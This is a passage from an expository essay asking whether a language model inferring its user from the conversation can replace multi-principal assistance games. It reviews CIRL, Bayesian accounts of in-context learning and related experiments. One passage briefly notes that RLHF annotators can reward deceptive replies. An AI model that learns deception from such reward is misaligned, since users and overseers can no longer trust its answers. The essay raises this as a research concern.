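# Inferring the individual user from the conversation, and whether it can replace modelling many principals

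## Assistance games, text predictors and the claim that one can stand in for the other

A large language model is a program that predicts text. What people write depends on who they are and what they want, so a program that predicts their writing well tends to pick up signs of both. For example, a nurse and a frightened parent describe the same rash in different words, and different sentences are likely to follow. The *assistance game* is a separate model of how a machine could learn what somebody wants. It comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In the game, a machine works for a person whose goal it is not given at the start and has to learn.

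The resemblance suggests that a language model that infers what its user is like from the conversation would already be doing what an assistance game does. A stronger version, the *substitution claim*, is that if the model does this afresh for every user, nobody needs to build an explicit model of many people's preferences. This may well be partly right, but it combines several steps, and some could hold even if others fail.

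### The assistance game

The person on whose behalf an assistant acts, and whose preferences define its success, is its *principal*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the relation between an assistant and a single principal as a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, who share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. (The title of their paper, shortened to CIRL, is the other common name for the assistance game.) The game consists of:

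- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ that the world can be in;
- the actions $\mathcal{A}^H$ open to the human and $\mathcal{A}^R$ open to the robot;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on which parameter $\theta$ is the true one;
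- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Chance draws a starting state and a $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both see the state, both act, and each observes what the other did. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

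The robot's *belief* is a probability distribution $b(\theta)$ over the possible parameters. After each human action, the robot multiplies the probability of every $\theta$ by the chance that a person with that $\theta$ would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to one.

In a simple example, a kitchen robot makes a person's morning drink, and $\theta$ is either coffee or tea. The robot starts with probability 0.6 on coffee. The right drink gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives −5, and asking first lowers the reward by 1. Brewing coffee at once has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, while asking and then brewing the right drink gives 9, so the robot should ask. Then the person walks in and reaches for the coffee jar, which coffee drinkers do nine mornings in ten and tea drinkers one in twenty. The robot's probability for coffee rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02),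 or about 0.96. Brewing coffee at once now has an expected reward of about 9.5, so the robot should no longer ask. The robot needs no separate rule for when to ask, because both decisions follow from the reward it shares with the person and its uncertainty about $\theta$.

Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer a reward function from observed behaviour, assume that the person acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way for the two to play an assistance game, and their office-supplies example shows why. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who looks only at the immediate reward makes two paperclips, worth 1.04.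 A robot that began with all values of $\theta$ equally likely then learns only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human had instead made one of each, the first two items would have been worth 0.04 less, but a robot that read this choice as near indifference would have made 50 of each, worth 50. People do something similar whenever they give a chat assistant background that they would not have needed for themselves.

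A theorem in the paper shows that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, not on the rest of the history. This explains much of the shortcut's appeal, because it seems to imply that a language model could replace an assistance game by forming such a belief while reading a conversation. But $\theta$ is the reward parameter, and a belief about it is different from a belief about whether the writer is a nurse or a parent. Even with the right belief, the model would still need the optimal policy that turns it into an action.

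### More than one principal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of humans with competing objectives only as a possible extension. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, with one robot acting for several people whose rewards may differ. Suppose Ana and Ben share the kitchen and a single pot. Coffee is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, while tea is worth 5 to Ana and 6 to Ben. A robot that maximises the sum brews coffee (12 against 11), and one that looks after whoever comes off worse brews tea (5 against 2). Even with all four values exactly right, the robot cannot choose until somebody gives it an *aggregation rule*, which turns several people's preferences into one choice. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the game is no longer fully cooperative, because the robot serves the aggregate while each person serves themselves.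 A person can therefore gain by misleading the robot, which a single principal had no reason to do. Under the sum rule, if Ben pretends that coffee is worth nothing to him, its total falls to 10 and the robot brews the tea he prefers.

### From text predictor to assistant

In *pretraining*, developers adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to the next piece of text across a very large collection of human writing. The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it produces more. In a chat product, this includes the earlier turns of the conversation and usually some instructions from the company that runs the service. The weights stay fixed while somebody uses the model, so it can learn about that person only by *in-context inference*, which means drawing conclusions from the text in the prompt.

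The broader ability to learn from examples in the prompt became prominent in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Researchers still disagree about how it works. *In Context Learning an Alignment Survey* lists two of the hypotheses. One is that the model recognises a task from pretraining and matches its output to that task. The other is that it runs something like a learning algorithm internally. The first resembles the idea of a predictor that infers a hidden author, though recognising a task is easier than working out what a stranger wants.

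Given a message about chest pain, a pretrained model that only predicts text may write the patient's next symptom, or another patient's reply, because that is what often follows on a web page. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant that answers the message. Developers first train it on example replies, then reward it for outputs that score well. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bases the scores on human annotators' comparisons of candidate replies. After post-training, the model's output leans towards what earned reward and is no longer a forecast of what a human writer would have put next.

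The annotators who gave that reward are mostly not the people who later use the product. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that annotators can mistake an unhelpful reply for a helpful one, which rewards deception, and that scoring one reply at a time discourages the model from asking what the user meant. Rachel Freedman, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues that RLHF would be unnecessary if pretraining taught a model all human values. A result about pure predictors therefore does not carry over to deployed assistants without further evidence, although none of this shows that post-training destroys the inferences a model learned to make in pretraining.

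### The claim in five premises

The substitution claim needs all of the following.

The first premise is that the model infers a *latent variable* from the prompt. This is an unobserved quantity that explains the text, such as the author's identity or goal.

Premise 2: That variable captures what this particular user wants.

Premise 3: Acting on the inference serves the user as the robot in an assistance game would.

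Premise 4: The assistant's own influence on the user does not corrupt the inference.

Premise 5: Serving each user in turn leaves no conflict between people that would need an aggregation rule.

Conclusion: An explicit model of many principals is unnecessary.

In the kitchen example, each premise can hold while the next fails. A robot that sees a person in a suit checking the time may correctly infer that the person is a commuter in a hurry, which satisfies Premise 1. But even if most commuters drink coffee, this one might not, and then Premise 2 fails despite the correct inference. A robot that is right about the coffee may still be bad at deciding when to brew and when to ask, which Premise 3 covers.

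Premise 4 relates to an assumption in the formal game, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static, meaning that chance sets it at the start and the robot cannot change it. If a robot serves someone coffee every day for a year, that person may become a coffee drinker, and the robot's prediction will then be accurate partly because of its own actions. The original assistance game does not handle this case either, so if Premise 4 is false, the problem is not unique to language models.

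Even if the first four premises are all true, they show only that the assistant serves one person well. The conclusion about many principals depends on Premise 5, which is false in the case of Ana and Ben. A defender of the claim has to argue that such cases are rare, because in most conversations a single user wants something that leaves nobody else worse off. That is a reasonable reply, but how many conversations it covers is an empirical question.

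### Who has argued for it

A forum post comparing ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, with the robot in CIRL comes closest to making the claim. Freedman objected that contractors rank ChatGPT's replies during fine-tuning, whereas one of the main attractions of an assistance game is that the machine keeps learning about its user and is never frozen for deployment. Freedman then asked whether the post was suggesting that ChatGPT takes on the contractors' values and carries them forward. The author accepted the contrast but answered that ChatGPT can still learn something about the user's preferences in context, and can in that way keep updating towards the user's values as in the CIRL game. This amounts to Premise 1, a cautious form of Premise 2 ("something" about the preferences), and a suggestion of Premise 3. The reply does not discuss the assistant's influence on the user or claim that an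 aggregation rule is unnecessary when there are many users.

Nora Belrose (2023) was blunter in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written for a forum debate about whether governments should pause AI development. She wrote that the assistance-game programme of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning". She was arguing that alignment research done without capable models to test had achieved little. That argument doesn't involve in-context inference, so her remark doesn't support the substitution claim.

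As evidence, Belrose linked to a review by Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, and to comments by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Shah replied that this was not his view. He distinguished what an AI system should do from how to get it to do that. Assistance games address the first question and deep learning the second, so one can use deep learning to solve an assistance game. He added that chat assistants have turned out rather like those the theory described, though he doubted that the theory had much to do with their arrival, and he considered the second question more pressing. Turner, in a message that another commenter passed on, did call assistance games mostly irrelevant, with moderate confidence. Shah seems to be right that new methods for building assistants do not make a definition of good assistance obsolete, but whether anyone needs to use that definition in training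 is a separate question.

A more recent forum post, *Alignment Is Proven Tractable* (2026), goes further on Premise 2. It argues that people can now convey to a computer both what our words mean and what our preferences actually are, which nobody could do ten years ago. But it also describes the choice of values as a hard philosophical, political and social problem, which is hard to reconcile with Premise 5. So none of these writers makes the whole argument. The five premises are a reconstruction of what its conclusion would need.

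Later work has given Shah's position some practical support. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants to help build houses in a Minecraft-like game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible house plans, where the human sees the plan and the assistant does not. The first assistant was a plain predictor. The researchers generated 10,000 episodes of a simulated human building houses, removed the plans from the data, and trained a network to predict the human's next action. The assistant then acted on predictions made with high confidence. The second assistant received further training to imitate an expert human helper. The third learned by playing the assistance game itself, using a network to estimate the hidden plan and a search procedure to choose actions based on that estimate.

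When helping a simulated human build unfamiliar houses, the predictor built 2.3% of the structure, the imitator 2.9% and the game-trained assistant 26%. The simulated human took 245 actions alone, 240 with the predictor and 179 with the game-trained assistant. Real players rated helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5 for the imitator, 3.1 for the game-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

This counts against the simplest reading of Premise 3, that a good forecast of the human is already good help. It is less clear how much it counts against language models. The imitator had only nine recorded episodes of a human helper to learn from, whereas language models learn from text full of people helping one another. The comparison also didn't include an assistant trained by RLHF, because the method does not transfer easily to a setting where two players act at once.

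Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how the same approach might work for chat. The messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be $\theta$. One language model would play the human with the task in mind, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had accomplished it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, since it would start out uncertain of the task and its reward would depend on the whole conversation. The proposal keeps the language model's ability to infer what its user wants and uses the assistance game as the training objective.

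## How a text predictor infers a hidden author

The first premise requires the model to infer a latent variable behind its prompt. Pretraining trains this inference only indirectly, because knowing who is writing improves the model's predictions.

Suppose a model has learned to predict messages on a baking forum where 70% of posters are novices and 30% are experts. Experts use a technical phrase such as "78% hydration" in half of their messages, and novices use one in a tenth of theirs. An expert's message is therefore five times as likely to contain such a phrase as a novice's. Before the model sees a new message, the odds that its author is an expert are 0.3 to 0.7. If the message contains such a phrase, the odds become 1.5 to 0.7, which is a probability of about 0.68. If the same person's next message contains another, the odds become 7.5 to 0.7 and the probability about 0.91. The probabilities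 before the evidence are the *prior*, and those after it are the *posterior*. The kitchen robot's belief about coffee and tea changed in the same way, but here the belief is about a *user type*, a category that helps to predict text.

A text predictor outputs text, however, so the posterior shows up only through its effect on the forecast. Suppose experts' questions get a one-line correction 80% of the time and a step-by-step explanation otherwise, while novices' questions get the one-line correction only 10% of the time. The probability of a one-line correction is 0.31 before the message, 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.1, or about 0.58, after the first technical phrase, and 0.74 after the second. Averaging the reply probabilities over possible authors, weighted by the posterior, gives the *posterior predictive distribution*. A perfect predictor of the forum would output this distribution even if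 nothing inside the predictor resembled a table of user types.

The second update assumes that, among posters of the same type, those who use one phrase are no more or less likely to use the other. If the poster copied both phrases from the same recipe, the second adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.68. A good enough predictor would learn this too, because the training text includes people copying recipes.

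### The general argument

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, extended this reasoning from two types to any family of hidden concepts. In their model, each pretraining document has one latent concept $\theta$. For short biographies, the concept might be the pattern in which a name comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. Chance draws $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$. A hidden Markov model, which is a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a word or word-piece (a *token*) from each, then produces the document. The concept fixes the probabilities of the moves. Since nobody labels the documents, the probability of a document is an average over all the concepts that could have produced it:

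$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T)=\int_{\Theta} p(o_1,\dots,o_T\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Now take a prompt made of $n$ examples, $S_n$, followed by an unfinished item $x$. Xie and colleagues use "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", to which GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. All the examples come from one true concept, $\theta^*$. The forecast for the next token $y$ again averages over concepts, but with posterior weights:

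$$p(y\mid S_n,x)=\int_{\Theta} p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid S_n,x)\,d\theta.$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior $p(\theta\mid S_n,x)$ is proportional to $p(S_n,x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$, the probability of the prompt under that concept times the prior. Dividing by $p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)$ changes only the overall scale, because that quantity is the same for every $\theta$. This gives

$$p(y\mid S_n,x)\;\propto\;\int_{\Theta} p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,
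\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

$r_n(\theta)$ measures how much better or worse, per example, $\theta$ explains the prompt than the true concept $\theta^*$ does. It is zero for $\theta^*$, so the exponential factor is 1. For a concept that does steadily worse, $r_n$ approaches a negative number, so $n\,r_n$ falls without limit as examples accumulate. The factor then goes to zero, and eventually only the true concept contributes to the forecast.

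Suppose an expert on the baking forum writes ten messages, five of which contain a technical phrase. Each message with a technical phrase multiplies the relative likelihood of "novice" by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each message without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Over the ten messages, the combined factor is about 0.006, so $r_n$ is about −0.51. The probability that the writer is a novice falls from 0.7 to about 0.014. After twenty messages in the same proportions, it is below one in ten thousand.

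Prompts don't look like pretraining documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples in a prompt are improbable and add noise. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the most probable output still converges on the right one. Two of these assumptions matter for inferring users.

The model can infer the true concept only if that concept belongs to the family it learned in pretraining. Otherwise, the integral contains no term for the concept, and no amount of evidence can select it.

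The concept $\theta^*$ must also be distinguishable from the other concepts. The difference between its predictions and those of any rival, added up over the tokens of one example, must exceed the noise from the unnatural joins. Longer examples help because they contain more informative text per join. When two concepts are too similar to tell apart, the prediction error still shrinks as examples get longer, because similar concepts predict similar text. That is enough for predicting text, but not for an assistant that has to distinguish between two people who write alike but want different things.

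To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens and only five concepts. They trained small transformers (the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models) and LSTMs (an older kind) on this data, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. When they pretrained a transformer on a single concept, or on random sequences, extra examples no longer improved accuracy. This supports the idea that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt comes from having to infer hidden concepts during training.

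The networks inferred the concept imperfectly. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%, although the order carried no information about the concept. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted pretraining text equally well, but the larger one was slightly more accurate in context, so a model's score on ordinary text does not fully determine how well it infers hidden concepts.

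### A user who fits neither type

Suppose a food chemist who has never baked joins the forum and uses technical phrases in 30% of messages, halfway between a novice's 10% and an expert's 50%. The posterior at first stays between the two types, but after 100 messages, 30 of them with a technical phrase, the evidence favours "expert" by a factor of about 1,260, and the posterior probability of an expert is above 0.99. The predictor then forecasts that half of the chemist's future messages will contain such phrases, when the true rate is 30%. It also forecasts that four replies in five will be one-line corrections, which will not help somebody who has never baked.

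More evidence has made the inference more confident without making it correct. The exponential factor favours whichever available concept fits best, and does so just as strongly when none fits well. In a related result on GINC, learning from the examples failed when Xie and colleagues generated prompts from five concepts absent from pretraining.

The internet contains far more than five kinds of author, and some experimental evidence suggests that this variety could help a model handle an unfamiliar one. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) used small transformers trained on artificial tasks to reproduce an effect that Raventós and colleagues had reported earlier. A transformer trained on few tasks acts as if those were the only ones that could occur. With enough different tasks, it acts as if any task from the wider distribution were possible, even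 though assuming only the training tasks would have been optimal for its training data. Similarly, a model trained on text from enough kinds of baker might handle the chemist without having seen text from one.

Xie and colleagues suggest another route, in which a model combines familiar parts, such as a known subject and a known sentence pattern, into a concept it never saw whole. Many unusual users probably just have a rare combination of ordinary traits. But the tasks of Aswadi and colleagues were regression problems, draws of balls from urns and simple random sequences. It is clear what lies between two such tasks but much less clear what lies between two kinds of people, so the effect makes the reply plausible without showing how widely it holds.

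### An author with beliefs and goals

The latent concept of Xie and colleagues is a pattern in text and need not be a person. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats the latent variable as an agent. In this picture, people in a population have different beliefs and desires, which give rise to an intention to communicate something, and the intention gives rise to the words. The training data contains only the words, but inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them helps to predict them. For example, to continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it helps to infer what else such a writer is likely to believe.

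Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect the next words much as a real author's state of mind would.

Andreas illustrated this with a toy experiment about an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has one author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, without any information about who wrote them. A simple linear classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token, so that state contained information about the author.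 This information also affected the text, since setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author made it produce that type's propositions 89% of the time.

The network as a whole had no view about the toy world, because one article it generated could contradict the next. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a language model to have its own belief about a proposition when the people who wrote its training text disagree. The beliefs are those of the author the model is currently imitating.

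The evidence from natural text is coarser. Andreas discusses a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable. It predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers set its value high or low, the network generated positive or negative reviews. Andreas also describes failures. In one, he gave a GPT-3 model the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", and the model added that she had always made it for the writer in childhood. No author with a consistent memory would write that. Today's models seldom make such crude mistakes, but the example shows that fluent text does not guarantee a coherent author.

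These experiments support a modest form of the first premise. The encyclopedia network inferred what an author believed, and the review network inferred an attitude towards a product. Training taught the networks to do this because both the belief and the attitude were highly predictive of the text that followed. A user's wishes may be harder to infer where they affect the text less.

### Tests on larger models

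If a large model updates a posterior over hidden causes, its forecasts should have properties that researchers can check without looking inside it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one called the *martingale property*. Roughly, it means that if you update by Bayes' rule on data drawn from your own forecasts, those forecasts should not change on average.

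After the first technical phrase on the forum, the probability that the poster is an expert is 0.68, and the probability that the next message will contain another such phrase is 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.1, or about 0.37. If the phrase appears, the probability of an expert rises to 0.91. If it doesn't, it drops to 0.54. These two probabilities average 0.68 when weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if a predictor invents the poster's next message and updates on it, its belief should stay the same on average, because it has received no new information.

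Falck and colleagues state the property for a series of observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ whose order carries no information:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k.$$

Given the same $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one. For example, if a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest, the predictions should not depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

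Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on biased coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and sentences about whether imaginary patients had a symptom and a disease, though they did not run every test on every model. Given 50 coin flips, most models generated 25 more that stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. They drifted more often when they generated 100 more. On the bell-curve numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the sentences about patients. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank too slowly as evidence accumulated. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

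The failures over short sequences are more telling than the drift over long ones. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps, so drift over long sequences is not very surprising. Falck and colleagues make this point and concentrated on short sequences because of it. A small chance of error at each step cannot so easily explain the failures there. However, the models are now several generations old, and order often does matter in conversation. "I'm allergic to nuts" followed by "sorry, that's my sister" means something different in reverse, so a chat model that responds to order may be doing the right thing.

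On the coin flips, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed the martingale property less well than the largest GPT-3 model. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, may be the cause. If so, the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant made it worse at this inference, but a comparison between a few commercial models cannot establish that.

More recently, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported a milder version of the problem. Two small post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to a list in the prompt. In the paper's main example, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed much of the drift, as did extra training that penalised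 differences between early and late forecasts.

But a stable belief can still be inaccurate. Without the five starting answers, Llama's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions was 50% under the distribution it eventually settled on, against 78% when the researchers asked once. With the starting answers, it was 78%. The extra training also had mixed effects on *calibration*, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Combined with five starting answers, it cut the calibration error on the commonsense questions from 0.11 to 0.07, but with one starting answer, the error on a set of science questions rose from 0.13 to 0.19. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee good calibration. They also suggest that the settling comes from a feedback loop in which the model conditions on its own recent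 answers. In any chat, an assistant's earlier replies are also part of the prompt.

### Evidence that counts for less each time

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took a different approach and asked whether a Bayesian formula could predict how a model's behaviour changes as its prompt grows. They showed models up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions in line with a particular persona, then measured the probability that the next answer would fit the persona too. They combined this with *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed quantity to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In their account, steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence. The log odds on the persona are then

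$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ the number of examples and $b$ the starting log odds. The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's average behaviour.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely choice. A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, so its successful predictions on new cases are better evidence than the shape of the curve alone.

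The formula differs from the textbook version in its exponent $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were zero, every new example would count as much as the one before, just as each technical phrase on the forum multiplied the odds by five. With a positive $\alpha$, later examples count for less. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for illustration, two technical phrases would have the weight of about 1.4, and the probability of an expert would be 0.81 instead of 0.91. This may be a sensible adjustment for real text, where two phrases from one person often come from the same source, as with the copied recipe. In the persona experiments, the discount describes what the models did, and the paper does not show that it was the right one.

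Bigelow and colleagues used small models, considered only two alternatives at a time, and noted that their formula fits averages better than the raw data. The substitution claim is also about inferring the user, whereas the persona in their examples belonged to the assistant, so the models inferred who was answering. A chat has two authors, and a model that produces the assistant's side needs to know only those things about the user that affect what the assistant would say.

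### On average and in a single conversation

Researchers on opposite sides of this dispute often mean different things by "Bayesian". Some mean that a model's forecasts, averaged over many prompts, are close to those Bayes' rule would give. Others mean that within any one conversation the model has a coherent belief, which is a single set of probabilities over possible authors that accounts for all its forecasts and doesn't depend on irrelevant features of the prompt. A model can be Bayesian in the first sense and still lack a coherent belief about the user.

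The strongest theoretical result concerns averages. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, consider a model that trains on many prompts, each containing examples from one randomly chosen mathematical function. The functions come in several types, such as straight-line and curved ones, and the model has to predict the next value. They show that its average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

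$$R(M)=R_{\text{BG}}(M)+R_{\text{PV}}.$$

$R_{\text{BG}}$, the *Bayes gap*, is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. $R_{\text{PV}}$, the *posterior variance*, is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would still have. The equation holds for any bounded predictor, even a very poor one, whose Bayes gap would be large. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, the Bayes gap shrinks as training prompts become longer and more numerous. For the posterior variance, they show that the error from not knowing the type of function shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer.

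In the experiments, a more standard transformer closely matched the ideal predictor. After a few examples, it was nearly as accurate as a predictor given the type from the start. The remaining uncertainty was about the particular function within the type, and reducing it takes more examples. The same may be true of people. A couple of messages may be enough to recognise an expert baker, while learning what this particular baker wants may take longer.

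The theorems establish less about language models than the title suggests. The training data is Bayesian by construction, since a hidden task is drawn at random and then the examples are drawn for it. The test prompts come from the same mixture, and when the inputs shift, the guarantee on the Bayes gap weakens in proportion to the shift. The theorems also don't cover post-training. They make it reasonable to expect Bayesian behaviour from a well-trained predictor on familiar material, which is roughly what Xie and colleagues expected too.

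Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, try to reconcile the two sides. They accept that changing the order of the evidence can change a model's forecast when it shouldn't, and measure the resulting loss of predictive accuracy in bits. On a two-symbol prediction task with 256 observed symbols, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 models fell short of the Bayesian forecast by 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. For comparison, the loss from predicting a fair coin flip is one bit. With that many observed symbols, counting how often each has appeared gives almost the same forecast as Bayes' rule, so this result doesn't show that the models are Bayesian. Short prompts give better evidence because the two methods disagree there, and the models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw counts, which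 give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

These gaps are small, but they are averages. Suppose the correct probability of a one-line reply on the forum is 0.58, and a model gives 0.78 if it reads the user's messages in one order and 0.38 if it reads them in the other. Averaged over the two orders, it is exactly right. But the user sent the messages in only one order, so the forecast is off by 0.2 either way. These errors add about 0.13 bits to the average log loss, more than six times the larger gap measured on Qwen, so swings this large were not typical there, though smaller ones could have been. By an inequality that Chlon and colleagues prove, an average gap of 0.020 bits still allows forecasts from different orderings to differ by around 0.17 in probability (as a root mean square).

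Aswadi and colleagues' main point is that it may be unclear what a model has inferred even when its forecasts are perfect at every step, because different posteriors can produce the same next forecast. On the baking forum, a predictor that puts 0.68 on "expert" and 0.32 on "novice" expects a technical phrase in the next message with probability 0.37. So does a predictor that is certain the poster is an in-between type who uses such phrases in 37% of messages. Their forecasts differ only further ahead. The undecided predictor gives a 17% chance that both of the next two messages will contain a technical phrase, and the certain one gives 14%.

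Aswadi and colleagues therefore recover a model's implied belief by having it generate many long continuations and estimating the hidden quantity from each. The spread of the estimates shows how uncertain the model is. They tested this on a small transformer trained on coin flips with every bias equally likely. When the transformer was given 32 flips, five of them heads, the spread closely matched the exact posterior, centred on a bias of about 0.18. The method works for this transformer because its long continuations stay close to the pattern it learned. In the larger models that Falck and colleagues tested, drift was most common in long continuations, so someone applying the method to those models could mistake drift for a belief.

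The difference between the two forum predictors matters in practice for an assistance game, because uncertainty is what gave the kitchen robot a reason to ask before it brewed. An assistant that is undecided between "novice" and "expert" could gain a lot from asking the user which they are, while one that is certain the user is an in-between type would gain nothing from asking, even though both make the same forecast of the user's next message.

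## Whether the thing inferred is what the user wants

The second premise of the substitution claim is that the variable a model infers captures what this particular user wants. This is hard to test because a prompt also contains signs of several other things, and evidence that a model has picked up one of those can be mistaken for evidence for the premise.

### Author, assistant, user type and preference

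Suppose a woman pastes an email from her father into a chat and asks for help replying. He writes that he can no longer manage the stairs in his house.

The prompt has several authors. The father wrote most of it, the daughter added one line, and the company that runs the chat service put its instructions at the top. A model that attributed the father's spelling mistakes to the daughter would misjudge her. The *assistant character* writes the text that comes next, so the model most directly needs to infer how that character answers such requests. The daughter also belongs to a user type, perhaps middle-aged women with an ageing parent, and she has her own preferences. She may want her father to move in with her, or she may dread the idea and want a kind way to avoid it. In an assistance game, the reward parameter $\theta$ stands for those preferences.

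A model could tell the authors apart, play the assistant convincingly and guess the daughter's age, and still have no information about whether she wants her father to move in.

Training on text rewards a model for representing a wish only as far as the wish changes the text. For a perfect predictor, the size of this reward has a simple formula. If $W$ is the wish and $Y$ the reply, knowing $W$ reduces the predictor's average loss by the *mutual information*

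$$I(W;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid W),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the reply in bits, and $H(Y\mid W)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the wish. On the baking forum, where experts get a one-line correction 80% of the time and novices 10%, knowing the poster's type saves 0.35 bits per reply. Now suppose that half the posters bake to sell and half bake for their families, and that the people who answer hardly notice, giving one-line corrections to 32% of the first group and 30% of the second. Knowing which group a poster belongs to saves about 0.0003 bits, roughly a thousandth as much. The poster may care about this difference far more than about their level of skill, but the training gives a network almost no reason to represent it.

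The argument has limits, because pretraining also covers the posters' own later messages. Somebody who sells bread will eventually mention customers, and people often write down what they want. So the premise is more plausible for wishes that people express, or that visibly change how others answer them, than for wishes they keep to themselves. Post-training does not remove this restriction, because annotators can reward a reply for serving a wish only if they can see the wish.

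### Why behaviour does not settle it

A model could predict everything a person will say and do without identifying what the person wants, because different wishes can produce the same behaviour. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that if an agent may be irrational, nobody can deduce its goals from its behaviour without further assumptions, and that observing the agent cannot supply those assumptions.

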